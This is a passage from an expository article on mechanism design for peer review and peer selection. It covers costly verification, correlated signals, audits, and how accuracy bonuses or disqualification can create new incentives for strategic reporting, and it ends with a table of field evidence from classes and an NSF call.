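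Organisers who adopt an impartial rule could keep running the test, but they would have to score the rankings under the old rule, because no ranking can improve its author's position under the new one. If rankings still favoured their authors under the old scoring, habit or hostility would be a more likely explanation than strategy.

### Paying for checks instead of reports

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study a designer who cannot pay the candidates but can check a claim, at a cost, before awarding the prize. In the rule they find optimal, the designer names a default winner and a threshold in advance. If everybody else claims a value below the threshold, the default winner gets the prize and the designer checks nothing. Otherwise, the designer checks the candidate with the highest claim, who wins only if the claim is true.

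Suppose the threshold is 60, and b and c compete against the default winner, a. If b is worth 50, it loses whether it reports 50 or claims 90, because the higher claim would lead to a check. The designer saves the cost of a check whenever neither b nor c claims more than 60, but a sometimes wins when b or c would have been a somewhat better choice.

The candidates in this model make claims about themselves. In a peer mechanism, the designer could also use rivals' reports to decide whom to check, as Rai's scheme for poverty relief uses neighbours' reports.

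Later researchers have added outside evidence. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* mentions work by Kattwinkel, by Pereyra and Silva, and by its own authors, in which the designer also has a signal correlated with the truth about the candidates. This signal can let the designer choose the right candidate while keeping honesty the best policy on average, given what each candidate believes about the others.

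Such a signal could reduce the need for audits. Suppose an agency has a land register that wrongly lists 20% of rich households as poor. Aid is worth 100, and the agency pays only claimants whom the register also lists as poor. For a rich household that doesn't know what the register contains, a false claim is then worth 20 on average instead of 100. Without the register, a penalty of 50 would not deter false claims even if the agency caught every liar. With it, the same penalty deters them if the agency catches two in five.

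But a rich household that knows the register lists it as poor still gains the full 100. The register also lists some poor households as rich, and they would go without aid unless the agency checked their cases.

### When the reward or penalty is part of the prize

Some combinations partly defeat their own purpose. An impartial rule stops reviewers from influencing their own chances through their reports, but rewarding honest reviewers with a higher place in the ranking makes this possible again.

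Adding the NSF's bonus for predicting the group's ranking to an impartial rule can penalize a reviewer for an honest opinion. In the earlier example, the reviewer who honestly ranked a speculative proposal first lost two-thirds of a place. If each place near the funding line changes the chance of winning a prize worth 100 by 0.05, that loss lowers the reviewer's expected winnings by about 3.3. Under the impartial rule alone, the honest ranking would not have lowered them.

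Reviewers could also reduce one another's bonuses. If one reviewer's ranking swaps two neighbouring proposals in the merged list, a rival who had predicted the original order perfectly loses a sixth of a place. Leaving a reviewer's own ranking out of the list used to judge that reviewer doesn't prevent this, because the ranking still counts in the lists used to judge others. Paying the bonus in money solves the problem if competitors don't care how much the others earn.

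Disqualification causes a similar problem when the next applicant in line takes the vacant place. Suppose a funder with four grants investigates reviewers who contradict each other, and wrongly disqualifies 5% of the honest people it investigates. The applicant in fifth place can contradict the one in fourth place to provoke an investigation, which could raise the fifth applicant's chance of a grant by up to 0.05, a gain worth up to 5. If the investigation exposes the lie, the fifth applicant loses only a grant they were not going to receive. The funder can remove this incentive by leaving the vacant grant unawarded, but then honest applicants lose a grant because someone else was disqualified.

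The classroom experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues also combined the reward with the prize, because marks for accurate grading counted towards the total that decided each student's rank and pay. Their proof assumes that students care about their own total at least as much as about all the other students' totals combined. This is less plausible when pay depends on rank, since a student just below the top quarter may have several rivals within a mark or two.

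Audits and payments can also conflict with anonymity. A designer can apply random dictatorship or a threshold to unsigned ballots, but has to know who wrote a report before paying or penalising its author.

### What people have tried

The combinations that people have tried in practice are mostly in education, where an instructor can find the right answer at a modest cost.

| Combination | Evidence so far |
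|---|---|
| Spot checks with a reward for matching the instructor | Three years in a large university class |
| Papers graded in advance, with a reward for accuracy | Classroom experiment with 69 students |
| Consensus bonus, with disqualification for not reviewing | One NSF call with 131 projects |
| Truth serum with public reports | Field experiment with 1,345 entrepreneurs |
| Peer prediction with spot checks | Theory |
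| Costly checks with correlated signals | Theory |
| Impartial rule with a small payment or audit | Apparently only a proposal |

The spot-checking system comes closest to routine use. Gao and colleagues report that it worked well in their class, where unchecked reports earned a flat reward instead of one based on peer prediction. The NSF call shows that a funder can run a bonus and a disqualification rule together, but nobody measured whether the reviewers were honest.

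The joint condition most favours the last combination in the table, since in theory even a tiny payment or audit would be enough. A course that already used an impartial rule could test this fairly simply by adding a small reward for matching the instructor's grades in half of its sections, then comparing the accuracy of students' reports between the two halves.
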